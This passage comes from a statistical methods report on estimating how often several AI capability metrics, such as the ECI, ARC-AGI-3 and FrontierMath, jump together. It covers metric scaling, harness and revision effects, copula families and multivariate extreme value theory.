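When Farmer and Lafond estimated the chance that solar modules would become cheaper than a competing technology, they assumed the two costs were independent, so the variance of the difference was the sum of the two variances. With a correlation of ρ, the variance would be smaller by 2ρ times the product of the volatilities. Their method therefore helps estimate the marginal distribution of each AI metric, but the dependence between metrics has to be estimated from other data.

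### Choosing a scale for AI metrics

Task length has no upper limit, so a logarithmic scale suits it, as it does costs. A percentage score cannot go above 100%, so its gains must shrink as it nears that limit, even if the models keep improving at the same rate. The usual solution is the logit, ln(s / (1 − s)), where s is the score as a fraction. A rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 73% to 88% are both about 1 on this scale.

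The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives some support for this choice. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into the index and models the expected score on each as a logistic curve that rises with the index. If these curves fit well, a one-point gain in the index adds the same amount to the logit of a benchmark's score wherever the score starts. The ECI itself is meant to be linear, so it needs no transformation.

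The logit becomes unstable near the ceiling. On a test with 43 problems, it is infinite once a model solves all of them. A common fix is to add half a problem to both the solved and the unsolved count. Even then, going from 42 solved problems to 43 raises the logit about twelve times as much as going from 21 to 22, so a single lucky answer could look like a jump.

A metric that has reached its ceiling cannot jump, so giving it a 5% chance of jumping would be a mistake. The forecaster has to replace it, and the replacement usually has a short history. An index such as the ECI lasts longer because new benchmarks can be added to it, but the forecaster should not pair it with one of its own components. According to Epoch AI, its mathematics and software engineering indices use subsets of the benchmarks in the general index. A joint jump in the general and mathematics indices would therefore partly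 count the same scores twice.

A benchmark's scoring formula can also affect the scale. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score on each level is the number of actions a human needed divided by the number the model needed, squared and capped at 1. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%. The squaring changes the size of a surprise measured in percentage points. On a logarithmic scale it has no effect for a level below the cap, because it doubles both the increment and the usual variation.

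After choosing the scale, the forecaster has to decide which trend to subtract. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, to about 15 points a year, which implies about 8 points a year before. A later rise of 15 points in a year is therefore about 7 points above the old trend but matches the new one. Growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024. If the forecaster kept subtracting the old trends, both metrics would show positive surprises year after year, and the link between them would look very strong. It seems better to treat 2024 as one possible shared shock and subtract the new trends afterwards, but this requires a rule for how much evidence justifies a new trend.

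### Periods, records and release dates

AI developers release models at irregular intervals. The table shows the first few record holders on the ECI after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The values come from Epoch AI, which estimates the trend since then at 14 points a year.

| Model | Release | ECI | Days since previous record | Increment | Increment minus trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
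| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | | | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 96 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 104 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 16 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

In a random walk, the typical change grows with the square root of the elapsed time. By this rule, o3's result is nearly twice as surprising as o1's because it came after only 16 days. But the rule ignores measurement error, which does not shrink when two releases are close together. Epoch's 90% intervals for these four models are about 3 to 5 points wide, so much of o3's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro could be noise.

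Fixed periods avoid the most extreme cases. A three-year history has twelve quarterly increments instead of three annual ones, but many of them are zero because the record did not change, and these zeros produce tied ranks that complicate fitting a copula. A forecaster could instead use the best model released in each quarter rather than the best so far. That series can fall, but it has gaps in quarters with no releases.

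The length of the period also changes the probability. A 5% chance per year is equivalent to about 1.3% per quarter. In a given year, two independent metrics with this chance have a 0.25% chance of both jumping, but only about a 0.065% chance of both jumping in the same quarter. Shorter periods remove most chance coincidences but keep the joint jumps that come from a single release, provided that the scores appear in the same quarter.

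Developers usually report many scores on the day they release a model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported scores of 98% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. OpenAI launched a newer version on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that this version scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, 9 points higher on a test of scientific work and 6.2 points higher on OpenAI's own test of long assignments.

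Such coincidences are partly real, because the same model did well on all the tests. But its abilities may have improved in different months and only become visible on the same day. Developers are also more likely to publish good results. A forecaster should fix the list of metrics in advance and include those the announcement leaves out.

Late testing, by contrast, can hide a joint jump. An independent evaluator may take weeks or months to score a model, and Epoch AI does not give a model an ECI value until it has results on at least four benchmarks. If the scores arrive in different calendar years, an annual series won't show the metrics jumping together. In the shared-shock example, where the joint probability is 2.1%, losing three in ten of the shocks this way would reduce the recorded probability to about 1.5%.

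Dating each score by when the model was released, not when it was tested, solves this for past data. The most recent period will still be missing some scores, so the forecaster should wait before recording that no metric jumped.

### When the measurement changes

A metric can also rise because someone changed how it is calculated. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, as it explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, and the time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. If the usual variation is half a doubling, comparing a corrected value for last year with an uncorrected one for this year would add up to 0.64 to the surprise, enough to turn a true surprise of 1.1 into a jump.

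FrontierMath changed more when Epoch published a new version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The new version has 43 problems in Tier 4, the hardest level, which originally had 50. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score on the original problems was about 5%. The difference between that score and one on the corrected set reflects both progress and the corrections.

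Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and combines the results into an index, revised the index in September 2026. The new version put GPT-6 Astra 6 points above OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On the previous version, the company said the two models performed similarly, as quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. Whether the index moved therefore depended on which tests it included.

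The ECI has a subtler version of this problem. Epoch AI fits the index to all the data at once, so new results can change the values of old models. A forecaster who collects each record from the news as it is reported will mix values from different fits. For example, ProPakistani reported a record of 161 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Subtracting 161 from a value published in September could count a revision as progress. All the values should come from the same fit.

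The largest effect comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had an official ARC-AGI-3 score of 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that the same model scored higher if it kept its earlier reasoning between moves and summarised old material when it ran out of space. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts the new score at 38.3%. That is nearly five times 7.8%, rather than the tripling in OpenAI's title, so the two figures may come from different sets of games.

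ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then published two results for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The model scores 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves its internal reasoning and condenses long conversations.

The previous record on the standard harness was 30.16%. The increment from there to 99.9% is 7.7 logits, of which 6.4 come from the change of harness. Settings also affect scores within a single harness. On the standard one, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum.

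There are good arguments for either harness. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, responding to OpenAI's results, accepted general-purpose settings available to all users, as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost. For measuring surprises, keeping the same harness matters more than which one it is. When a test changes, the forecaster should find at least one model with scores on both versions, calculate increments only within each version, and join the two series at that model.

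### Was September 2026 a joint jump?

GPT-6 Astra's release shows how much these choices matter. The table compares its scores with the previous records on ARC-AGI-3 (standard harness) and the ECI. For the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4 set, the baseline is the best earlier model in the figures that the software company Vellum took from OpenAI's announcement.

| Metric | Before | GPT-6 Astra | Rise in points | Rise in doublings | Rise in logits |
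|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 30.16% | 62.7% | 32.5 | 1.06 | 1.36 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 97.6% | 9.8 | 0.15 | 1.73 |
| ECI | 165 | 167 | 2 | | |

The rise on ARC-AGI-3 was more than three times the rise on FrontierMath in percentage points, but smaller in logits.

The ECI did not jump. At 14 points a year, 2 points is about seven weeks of ordinary progress, and less than the width of Epoch's 90% intervals for the earlier record models in the table above. Those models typically differed from the trend by about 2 points, so the surprise would be only about 1 even without subtracting the trend. Therefore, no pair that includes the ECI had a joint jump.

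ARC-AGI-3 is harder to judge because it came out in March 2026 and has no yearly increments. Using its own history, a forecaster can at best compare the steps between records. The best score at launch was 0.37%, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives 7.8% as the record before Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July.

| Step | Rise in points | Rise in doublings | Rise in logits |
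|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37% to 7.8% | 7.4 | 4.40 | 3.13 |
| 7.8% to 30.16% | 22.4 | 1.95 | 1.63 |
| 30.16% to 62.7% | 32.5 | 1.06 | 1.36 |

September's step was the largest of the three in points and the smallest on both other scales. In logits, it was below the average of the earlier steps, so it was not a jump. In points, it was 1.67 standard deviations above their average, just over the threshold of 1.645. But there were only two earlier steps, and with Farmer and Lafond's correction, a step at least this large has a probability of about 20%.

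That figure is also sensitive to which scores count as records. The Decoder also mentions scores of around 20% for Anthropic's Fable-class models. If one of these counts as a record between 7.8% and 30.16%, the earlier steps are much closer in size, and the probability of September's step falls from 20% to 0.7%.

There is also some doubt about what the ARC-AGI-3 record measures. Opus 5 was the first record holder built after the benchmark's format became public. It improved on its predecessor far less on Witness, a private benchmark of similar puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. There is no evidence that Anthropic trained it on the actual tasks, but The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may have used puzzles of this kind. If so, part of July's rise was specific to one test, and a forecaster interested in general reasoning would not want to count that part as a jump.

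A forecaster who had chosen ARC-AGI-3 and the ECI in advance would record no joint jump for September 2026 on any of these scales. If they had instead chosen ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath, they could not yet tell whether the two had jumped together, because the corrected FrontierMath set was less than three months old and neither metric had enough history to establish its usual increment.

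## Choosing and fitting a copula

In twenty years of data, there will usually be no year when two metrics both have a surprise in their top 5%, even if such joint jumps are ten times as common as under independence. The standard alternative to counting them is to assume a family of copulas, which is a formula with one or two adjustable parameters, and choose the parameters that best match the ranks of the surprises. The parameters set how closely the metrics move together over the whole record, but the family determines how much of that link remains when both metrics jump, and ordinary years contain little evidence about that.

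### The main families

The Gaussian copula converts each rank to the corresponding value of a normal variable and joins the two values with a bivariate normal distribution:

C(u, v) = Φ_ρ(Φ⁻¹(u), Φ⁻¹(v)),

where Φ_ρ is the distribution function of a normal pair with correlation ρ. Lambda is zero in both tails unless ρ is 1. This copula suits metrics that share many small influences, such as steady growth in spending on computing power, with no single influence large enough to cause a jump.

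The Student t copula starts from the same normal pair and divides both values by the same random number, √(ξ/ν), where ξ follows a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom. When the divisor is small, both values become extreme together. The coefficient lambda is the same in both tails, 2 × T(√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ))), where T(x) is the chance that a Student t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom exceeds x. Schmidt (2006), in *Coping with Copulas*, points out that lambda is positive even when the correlation is zero. With 4 degrees of freedom, it is then about 0.08. The t copula suits a field where calm and turbulent years affect every metric at once. It also makes one metric more likely to leap while the other collapses, which a forecaster may find hard to believe of two tests taken by the same models.

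The Gumbel, Clayton and Frank copulas are *Archimedean*, meaning that they have the form C(u, v) = φ⁻¹(φ(u) + φ(v)) for some decreasing function φ. When dependence is positive, a simple process can produce this form. Suppose each metric's surprise is the best of W independent attempts, where W is the same for both metrics but varies from year to year and need not be a whole number. The metrics then move together only because they share W, and the distribution of W determines their copula.

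If W is occasionally enormous, the result is the Gumbel copula,

C(u, v) = exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ)), with θ at least 1.

The Gumbel copula's upper lambda is 2 − 2^(1/θ) and its lower lambda is zero, so it suits metrics whose largest jumps tend to coincide but whose worst stalls do not. This fits a field where an occasional discovery leads to many successful attempts. Longin and Solnik's model of extreme share returns has the same dependence, with their α equal to 1/θ. In that model, θ between the American and British markets was about 1.54 for falls and 1.14 for rises. Some papers, including the one by Frahm and colleagues, write θ for what is 1/θ here, so it is worth checking the definition before copying a value.

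If W is sometimes close to zero, the result is the Clayton copula,

C(u, v) = (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ), with θ above 0.

The Clayton copula has a lower lambda of 2^(−1/θ) and an upper lambda of zero. AI metrics would show this pattern if a chip shortage slowed work on every task but each breakthrough improved only one.

The survival Clayton copula is the Clayton copula with u and v replaced by 1 − u and 1 − v, which swaps the two tails. It matches a process in which the tightest of W bottlenecks limits each metric, so both metrics jump in a year with almost no bottlenecks.

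If W is always at least 1 and rarely large, the result is the Frank copula,

C(u, v) = −(1/θ) × ln(1 + (e^(−θu) − 1)(e^(−θv) − 1) / (e^(−θ) − 1)).

This copula has no tail dependence in either direction, and joint extremes are rarer under it than under the Gaussian copula. It is a reasonable choice for metrics that move together in ordinary years but jump for separate reasons.

None of these formulas contains a shared shock explicitly. The Marshall–Olkin copula does. Schmidt introduces it with two components of a machine, each of which fails when its own shock or a common shock arrives. The same formula applies if each metric's surprise is the larger of its own shock and a common one. In the symmetric case it is

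C(u, v) = min(u × v^(1−α), v × u^(1−α)),

and its upper lambda is α. The drawback is that whenever the common shock is the larger for both metrics, they have exactly the same rank. With α at 0.5 this would happen in one year out of three. Real discoveries help some metrics more than others, so the smoother Gumbel copula is usually more believable.

### The same Kendall's tau, different joint probabilities

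To see how much the family matters, take two metrics with a Kendall's tau of 1/3. For three of the families, a short formula gives the parameter that produces this tau:

- Gaussian: ρ = sin(π × tau / 2) = 0.5. The t copula has the same formula.
- Gumbel: θ = 1 / (1 − tau) = 1.5.
- Clayton: θ = 2 × tau / (1 − tau) = 1. The survival Clayton copula has the same formula.

Frank's parameter has to come from a numerical search, which gives 3.31.

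The joint probability at the 5% level is C(0.95, 0.95) − 0.90. For the Gumbel copula, setting both arguments to u reduces the formula to a power:

C(u, u) = u^(2^(1/θ)).

When θ is 1.5, the exponent is 2^(2/3) = 1.587. So C(0.95, 0.95) is 0.95^1.587 = 0.9218, and subtracting 0.90 leaves a joint probability of 2.18%. At the 1% level, C(0.99, 0.99) is 0.99^1.587 = 0.9842, and subtracting 0.98 leaves 0.42%.

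For the Clayton copula with θ at 1, the formula becomes

C(u, u) = 1 / (2/u − 1) = u / (2 − u).

This gives 0.95 / 1.05 = 0.9048 and a joint probability of 0.48%. At the 1% level, the joint probability is 0.99 / 1.01 − 0.98 = 0.020%. If each metric jumps with probability p, the joint probability is 2p² / (1 + p). This is just under twice the probability under independence, p², however rare the jumps are.

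Under the survival Clayton copula, the probability that two metrics are both in their top 5% equals the probability that both are in their bottom 5% under the Clayton copula, which is 0.05 / 1.95, or 2.56%. Calculating the joint top-5% probability for the Gaussian and t copulas requires numerical integration.

| Copula with tau of 1/3 | Lower lambda | Upper lambda | Joint jump, 5% level | Joint jump, 1% level |
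|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clayton (θ = 1) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.48% | 0.020% |
| Frank (θ = 3.31) | 0 | 0 | 0.74% | 0.033% |
| Gaussian (ρ = 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 1.22% | 0.13% |
| Student t (ρ = 0.5, ν = 4) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.69% | 0.29% |
| Gumbel (θ = 1.5) | 0 | 0.41 | 2.18% | 0.42% |
| Survival Clayton (θ = 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 2.56% | 0.50% |

The two metrics jump together about once in 210 years with the Clayton copula and about once in 39 years with the survival Clayton copula, although both copulas have the same tau. At the 1% level, a joint jump is about 25 times as likely with the survival Clayton copula as with the Clayton copula.

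The Clayton and Gaussian copulas both have an upper lambda of zero, but the Gaussian joint probability at the 5% level is two and a half times the Clayton one. Switching from the Gaussian to the t copula, which makes lambda positive, raises the joint probability by only about 40% at the 5% level but more than doubles it at the 1% level.

None of the six families handles rare shared shocks well. In the earlier shared-shock example, the metrics are independent in 98% of years and their joint probability is 2.1%. Their Kendall's tau is only about 0.04, because almost every pair of years involves no shock. A Gumbel copula with that tau gives a joint probability of about 0.5%, a quarter of the true value, even though Gumbel is one of the families with the strongest upper tail. Someone who believes in rare shared shocks should therefore model them directly.

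### Fitting the parameter

*Everything You Always Wanted to Know about Copula Modeling* (2007) introduces copula fitting to hydrologists with a small fictitious data set. The five invented years of data from the first section can do the same here.

The first step, dividing each rank by n + 1 (where n is the number of years), produced the last two columns of that table. Statisticians call these values pseudo-observations because they stand in for the unknown true probability levels. Dividing by n would give the best year a value of exactly 1, where some of the formulas become infinite.

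The quickest way to estimate a copula's parameter is to calculate Kendall's tau and solve the formulas above for the parameter, a method known as inversion of tau. These five years have a tau of 0.6, which gives a Gaussian correlation of 0.81, a Gumbel parameter of 2.5 and a Clayton parameter of 3. The joint probabilities at the 5% level are then 2.5% for the Gaussian copula, 3.5% for the Gumbel and 0.87% for the Clayton.

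Inversion of tau is simple and insensitive to any single extreme value. But it gives the Clayton and survival Clayton copulas the same parameter, so it can't help to choose between them. Maximum pseudo-likelihood can. It uses the copula's density, c(u, v), which measures how concentrated the probability is around each point. For the Clayton copula the density is

c(u, v) = (1 + θ) × (uv)^(−θ−1) × (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−2−1/θ).

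The forecaster sums the log of the copula density over all the pseudo-observations and finds the θ that maximizes the total. The independence copula has a density of 1 everywhere, so its total is zero.

| Copula | Best θ | Log pseudo-likelihood | Joint jump, 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clayton | 2.4 | 1.77 | 0.76% |
| Survival Clayton | 4.5 | 3.40 | 4.3% |

The survival Clayton copula fits better. Its log-likelihood is 1.63 higher, so the observed ranks are about five times as likely under it. However, 1.28 of that difference comes from year 5, when both metrics had their best result, so the choice between a joint probability of 0.76% and one of 4.3% depends mostly on a single year.

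For the survival Clayton copula, inversion of tau gives a joint probability of 4.0%, close to the 4.3% from pseudo-likelihood. So the fitting method matters much less here than the family. In simulations by Frahm and colleagues, estimating the margins first and the copula second gave about the same average error as estimating everything at once, and using ranks for the margins also made little difference. They also warned that an estimate based on a specific family is biased if the family is wrong.

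One suggestion for data with different upper and lower tails is to fit the copula only to observations in the corner of interest. This makes sense with thousands of daily share prices, but twenty annual surprises would leave too few observations in that corner.

### Testing the fit

A goodness-of-fit test checks whether a fitted copula is compatible with the data. Many of these tests use the empirical copula, C_n(u, v), which is the share of years in which the first metric's pseudo-observation is at most u and the second's is at most v. The test statistic adds up the squared differences between the empirical and fitted copulas:

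S = Σ (C_n(u_i, v_i) − C(u_i, v_i))².

A large S suggests that the family is wrong, but how large it needs to be depends on the family, the parameter and the number of years. *An overview of the goodness-of-fit test problem for copulas* (Fermanian, 2012) discusses how hard it is to find a statistic whose threshold doesn't vary in this way and to calculate reliable p-values. Analysts usually use simulation instead. They generate thousands of artificial records from the fitted copula, refit the copula to each one and recalculate S. The p-value is the share of artificial records with a larger S than the real one.

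These tests have little power on short series. *Omnibus Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Copulas* (2006) reports a large simulation study of how sample size and the strength of dependence affect them. Joint jumps are especially difficult because the copula families differ most where both metrics are extremely high, and the record may contain no such observations. With a tau of 1/3, a twenty-year record has a 91% chance of containing no year with both metrics in their top 5% if the copula is Clayton, and a 64% chance if it is Gumbel. Most such records would therefore look the same in that region under either copula.

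A forecaster can discard a family that the test rejects, but failing to reject a family is weak support for it. Some analysts skip the p-value and pick the family with the smallest S. This method always selects a family, even when every candidate fits badly.

### Flat records and tied ranks

The procedure so far assumes that no two surprises are equal. A record that stays flat for several quarters breaks this assumption. Here are the invented increments of two records over eight quarters:

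| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

There are 28 pairs of quarters. The metrics put the quarters in the same order in 12 pairs and in opposite orders in 2, and the other 14 pairs are tied in at least one metric. Subtracting the share of all pairs in opposite orders from the share in the same order gives a Kendall's tau of 0.36. Leaving out the tied pairs raises tau to 0.71. A Gumbel copula would give a joint probability at the 5% level of 2.3% with a tau of 0.36 and 3.9% with a tau of 0.71. If the analyst breaks the ties arbitrarily, tau can be anything from −0.14 to 0.86.

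Lumpy data do not determine a unique copula, as Geenens's reading of Sklar showed, so better arithmetic can't remove this ambiguity. Genest and Nešlehová (2016), in *Copula modeling for discrete data*, add that some functions that satisfy Sklar's equation for such data are not copulas. In Schmidt's example of two dice, the faces determine the copula only at multiples of one sixth. Fitting a parametric family hides the problem, because the family's formula fills in the gaps. Faugeras, in *Inference for copula modeling of discrete data*, warns that the parameter may then be impossible to identify and that the resulting model may be impossible.

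Unlike dice rolls, flat records have ties only at the bottom, in the quarters without progress. If the positive increments vary continuously, the copula is still unique in the upper corner, so the joint probability of a jump is well defined. The ties mainly make the estimate of the copula's parameter less reliable.

A forecaster can treat a flat quarter as an incomplete observation. In the example, each metric is flat in five of the eight quarters, so a flat quarter shows only that the surprise is somewhere in the lowest five eighths of its distribution. The pseudo-likelihood can then use the probability of that whole range instead of the density at one invented point. Using longer periods reduces the number of ties but leaves fewer observations.

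### More than two metrics

Two metrics form one pair, three form three pairs, and ten form 45. Copula models for several metrics differ mainly in how much they let dependence vary between pairs.

An exchangeable copula treats every metric alike. The Gumbel copula extends to any number of metrics by adding more terms inside the bracket, but it still has only one parameter, so every pair has the same tau. This restriction matters less if the question concerns the group as a whole. Suppose three pairs have taus of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which average 1/3. Separate Gumbel copulas give joint probabilities at the 5% level of 3.0%, 2.0% and 1.5%. The exchangeable model gives 2.2% for every pair, which is too low for the first pair and too high for the third, but very close to the average of the three.

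A factor copula assumes that one or more hidden causes affect all the metrics. In the simplest version, metric i has the value

X_i = a_i × M + √(1 − a_i²) × e_i,

where M is the common factor, e_i is noise specific to the metric, and a_i is the metric's loading, or sensitivity to the factor. If M and the noise are normal, the correlation between two metrics is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.71 therefore give a correlation of 0.5. The simplified Gaussian copula that banks used before 2008 is this model with equal loadings. Giving M a heavier upper tail than the noise makes the metrics jump together more often, which is a natural way to represent occasional discoveries that help everything.

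A vine copula builds the joint distribution from two-metric copulas. For metrics A, B and C, the forecaster might first choose one copula for A and B and another for B and C. The derivative of each copula gives the distribution of one metric given the value of the other, so the forecaster can use it to recalculate the levels of A and C in each year given B. For example, with a Clayton parameter of 1, a value of A at its 95% level is only at its 91% level once we know that B was also at its 95% level. A third copula then joins the recalculated levels of A and C. The vine copula's density is the product of the three copulas' densities.

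Vines are the most flexible of these models because each two-metric copula in a vine can come from a different family, but they also require the most decisions. A vine for five metrics has ten of these copulas and 480 possible arrangements, so the modeller has to choose an arrangement as well as a family for each copula.

| Model | 3 metrics | 5 metrics | 10 metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchangeable Gumbel | 1 | 1 | 1 |
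| One normal factor, equal loadings | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One normal factor, separate loadings | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Gaussian, separate correlations | 3 | 10 | 45 |
| Vine, one parameter per link | 3 | 10 | 45 |

With three metrics, separate loadings save nothing compared with separate correlations. They only become economical with larger groups.

Ten to thirty observations are enough to estimate only one dependence parameter, and even that with a large sampling error. A vine copula fitted to twenty years of data would mostly describe noise. The sensible choices are an exchangeable copula or a factor copula with equal loadings, fitted to the average Kendall's tau of all the pairs. If two metrics are closely related, such as two coding tests, combining them before fitting is better than adding a parameter for their relationship. Separate loadings are worth considering only if outside evidence, such as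 similar metrics with longer histories, can supply them.

### Is the choice arbitrary?

The probability theorist Thomas Mikosch made the best-known case against copulas at a conference on extreme value analysis in Gothenburg in August 2005. His written version, *Copulas*, compares their growing popularity to the emperor's new clothes. The journal *Extremes* published it with a discussion in 2006.

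Mikosch's main complaint was that people seldom give any reason for choosing a copula family except mathematical convenience. He showed that an Archimedean copula is just a transformed version of the distribution of independent variables, and asked when anyone would use one to model genuine dependence. He objected to the t copula because it applies the same random number to every metric. He argued that extreme value copulas, including the Gumbel copula, are appropriate only for data that are themselves maxima, such as the highest water level each year.

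de Vries and Zhou (2006), in *Discussion of ‘Copulas*, recalled that most of the discussants in Gothenburg had agreed with Mikosch that copulas add little to the understanding of multivariate problems. They did not necessarily disagree themselves, but offered two examples from economics in which it helps to separate dependence from the margins. They also argued that the problem at hand should motivate the choice of copula, which is close to Mikosch's own advice. Embrechts (2009), in *Copulas*, looked back on the period and suggested "Demystifying the copula craze" as an alternative title for the article.

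The defence that copulas separate the margins from the dependence is strong for joint jumps. A forecaster who defines a jump as a surprise with a 5% chance has already fixed the margins, so only needs to estimate the dependence. Mikosch also objected that ranks ignore magnitude, since multiplying all the data by 10^50 would leave the fitted copula unchanged. This matters only if the forecaster wants to know how far the metrics went past their thresholds, as well as whether both crossed them.

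His complaint about convenience is harder to answer, because the choice of family changed the joint probability by a factor of more than five at a tau of 1/3. The shared-effort process gives us a way to interpret the Archimedean families, but it doesn't show that AI progress works that way. The Gumbel copula is somewhat better justified for record scores than for share prices, because a year's record is the best result among many models. However, the models are still too few and too closely related to meet the assumptions of the theory behind it.

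A forecaster can argue for a copula family based on what causes jumps, and show the results from other families. With a tau of 1/3, someone who expects large advances to help several metrics at once could report the Gaussian, t and Gumbel results, which range from 1.2% to 2.2%. Including the Clayton copula would require a reason to think that metrics stall together but jump separately, and would lower the bottom of the range to 0.48%.

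Mikosch preferred to model the extremes directly. In *How to model multivariate extremes if one must?* (2004), he contrasted copulas with multivariate regular variation, a condition on how the probabilities of extreme events shrink as the events become larger. This condition describes the direction of an extreme as well as its size, so it can distinguish years when one metric jumps from years when both do. The approach keeps ordinary years from determining the tail, but Mikosch acknowledged that estimation is difficult and requires large samples.

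## Extrapolating to rarer events with multivariate extreme value theory

Modelling the extremes directly, as Mikosch preferred, lets a forecaster extrapolate from moderately rare joint events to rarer ones that nobody has observed. Multivariate extreme value theory has two main rules for how fast the joint probability falls as the jumps become rarer. For a fairly typical pair of metrics, the two rules differ by a factor of about two for each tenfold step in rarity, such as from the 10% level to the 1% level.

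*A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (Belzile, Dutang and colleagues, 2022) reviews the two standard limit laws for a single metric. The largest of many independent observations approximately follows a generalized extreme value distribution, and the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. Each law has a version for several metrics. The examples below use two invented metrics, one for coding and one for mathematics.

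### Block maxima and Pickands' function

A block maximum is the largest value in a period. With two metrics, the forecaster records the year's largest coding surprise and its largest mathematics surprise. The two can come from different models in different months, which fits the definition of a joint jump.

As the number of results per year grows, the copula of the yearly maxima approaches a limit. Einmahl, Krajina and Segers (2008), in *A method of moments estimator of tail dependence*, write this limit with a function l(x, y) that doubles when x and y both double. It is therefore enough to know l where x and y add up to 1. Its values there form Pickands' dependence function, A(w) = l(1 − w, w), and the limit copula is

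C(u, v) = exp(ln(uv) × A(ln v / ln(uv))).

On a graph of A against w, with w running from 0 to 1, A is a flat line at height 1 if the two maxima are independent. If they are completely dependent, it is a V that starts at 1, falls to 0.5 in the middle and returns to 1. Every other case is a convex curve between the flat line and the V.

When u and v are equal, the formula reduces to C(u, u) = u^(2A(1/2)), and it follows that

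lambda = 2 − 2A(1/2).

A curve with A(1/2) = 0.8 therefore has a lambda of 0.4. The Gumbel copula with θ = 1.5 is close to this, with A(1/2) = 0.794.

Independence is the only one of these limits with a lambda of zero (Ferreira, 2011, *A new estimator for the tail-dependence coefficient*). A forecaster who fits such a model to two metrics that move together at all will therefore get a positive lambda, whether or not their extremes tend to occur together.

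Ferreira's estimator illustrates this. It takes the higher of the two rank levels in each period, averages these to get m, and sets lambda to 3 − 1/(1 − m). For the largest monthly falls of the Dow Jones and NASDAQ share indices between 1994 and 2004, it gave 0.53. With unlimited data from a normal pair with a correlation of 0.5, m would be 0.615 and the estimate of lambda 0.40, although the true lambda is zero and even chi(0.95) is only 0.24. The formula is sound for data that follow a limit copula, which the normal pair does not.

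Using real maxima doesn't fix the method, because the dependence between the metrics weakens as each maximum is taken over more models. Suppose that each model's coding and mathematics surprises are a normal pair with a correlation of 0.5, that different models are independent, and that a metric jumps when its yearly maximum is in the top 5% of its distribution. With one model a year, the probability that both metrics jump is 1.2%. It falls to 0.69% with ten models and 0.44% with a hundred, approaching the 0.25% for independent metrics. This limit would be a poor approximation for the number of important models released in a year.

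### Threshold exceedances

The block maxima method uses only the best result in each period. The alternative is to keep every observation in which at least one metric exceeds a high threshold. The limit distribution for these observations is the multivariate generalized Pareto distribution, which Rootzén and Tajvidi introduced in 2006.

Lescart, Kiriliouk and Naveau (2026), in *A sub-asymptotic model for bivariate threshold exceedances*, describe it in a form that is easy to interpret. First convert each surprise to an exponential scale by taking −ln(p), where p is the chance of a larger surprise. A surprise at the 10% level becomes 2.3 and one at the 1% level becomes 4.6. The amounts by which the two metrics exceed the threshold are then

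E − S₁ and E − S₂.

E is an exponential random variable with mean 1 that measures how far the leading metric exceeds the threshold. S₁ and S₂ are shortfalls, which measure how far each metric trails the leading one, so the leading metric's shortfall is zero. The shortfalls are independent of E.

Suppose that the trailing metric is always ln 5 (about 1.6) behind, and that each metric is equally likely to lead. The trailing surprise is then five times as common as the leading one, so a 1-in-100 surprise in the leader comes with a 1-in-20 surprise in the other, and a 1-in-1,000 surprise comes with a 1-in-200 one. A third of the jumps in each metric come with a jump in the other, and this fraction is the same at every level above the threshold. This property is called threshold stability.

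In a normal pair, by contrast, the shortfall grows with the size of the event. With a correlation of 0.5, a coding surprise at the 1% level (2.33 standard deviations) typically comes with a mathematics surprise half that size, which is at the 12% level. A coding surprise at the 0.1% level typically comes with a mathematics surprise at the 6% level. The mathematics surprise is therefore about 12 times as common as the coding surprise in the first case and about 61 times as common in the second. Generalized Pareto models can't represent this growth because they make the shortfalls independent of E.

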